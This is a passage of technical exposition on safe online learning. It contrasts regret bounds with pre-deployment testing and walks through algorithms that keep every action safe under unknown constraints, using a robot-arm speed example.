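The regret bound guarantees that training will reach a certain average, whereas a test can only confirm that a policy is already good enough. Even after a million rounds of training, the bound doesn't guarantee a policy that could pass the test in the table's last row, although one may exist. The test is also valid only if the recorded harm is the real harm and the test conditions match those in use.

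### When the inference goes through

If the learner starts with a policy it knows to be safe, transitions are fixed, and the environment resets between episodes, the algorithms of Zuo and Stradi keep the expected cost within budget in every training episode with high probability. Safety then doesn't have to be inferred from a total over episodes.

Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, go further and require every action to be safe. An unknown but fixed function determines whether an action is safe in a given situation, and the learner receives a noisy reading of it after each choice. Like S-OPS, their method needs a safe starting point, here a set of actions that are safe whatever the function is.

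Their learner keeps every constraint function consistent with the readings so far. It builds an optimistic set of actions that at least one of these functions allows, and a cautious set of actions that all of them allow. An ordinary online learning algorithm picks an action from the optimistic set, and the learner converts it into one from the cautious set.

For example, suppose a robot arm moves at a speed $a$ between 0 and 1, and the strain $\theta a$ must not exceed 1. The value of $\theta$ is unknown but lies between 1 and 2, so speeds up to 0.5 are certainly safe. The robot moves at 0.5 and measures the strain. Once the readings narrow $\theta$ to between 1.2 and 1.3, the optimistic set includes speeds up to about 0.83, and the cautious set includes speeds up to about 0.77. If the algorithm recommends 0.83, the robot scales this down to about 0.77. The difference shrinks as the robot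 takes more readings.

For linear constraints and losses, Sridharan and Yoo obtain regret of order $\sqrt T$, improving on the best earlier rate of $T^{2/3}$. With high probability, every action in the run is safe. Regret is measured against the best fixed action that is safe in every round.

This works because the robot also learns about higher speeds from measurements at a safe speed. If it had to choose between a safe corridor and an unexplored one, it might learn nothing about the unexplored corridor by walking along the safe one. A learner that must never make a mistake would then have to stay out of the unexplored corridor forever, and its regret would grow linearly if that corridor were better. Sridharan and Yoo define a measure of this conflict between staying safe and gathering information. They prove that if the average of this measure stays large, no safe algorithm can bring the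 average regret to zero.

The inference can also hold for a system that trained unsafely in a simulator, if the developer can test it there before use. If the positive violation averages $v$ over the training policies, the earlier limit on the number of bad rounds implies that at least half of them have a violation of at most $2v$. If the developer draws ten policies at random, the chance that none meets this bound is at most 1 in 1,024.

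The developer can then test each of the ten in fresh episodes and keep one that passes. With ten candidates, it is more likely that an unsafe one passes by chance, so each needs about $5.3/p$ harmless episodes instead of $3/p$ for the same overall confidence. For a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, that is 5,300 episodes per candidate, or 53,000 in all. The evidence that the deployed candidate is safe comes from this test, while the regret bound is used to produce the candidates.
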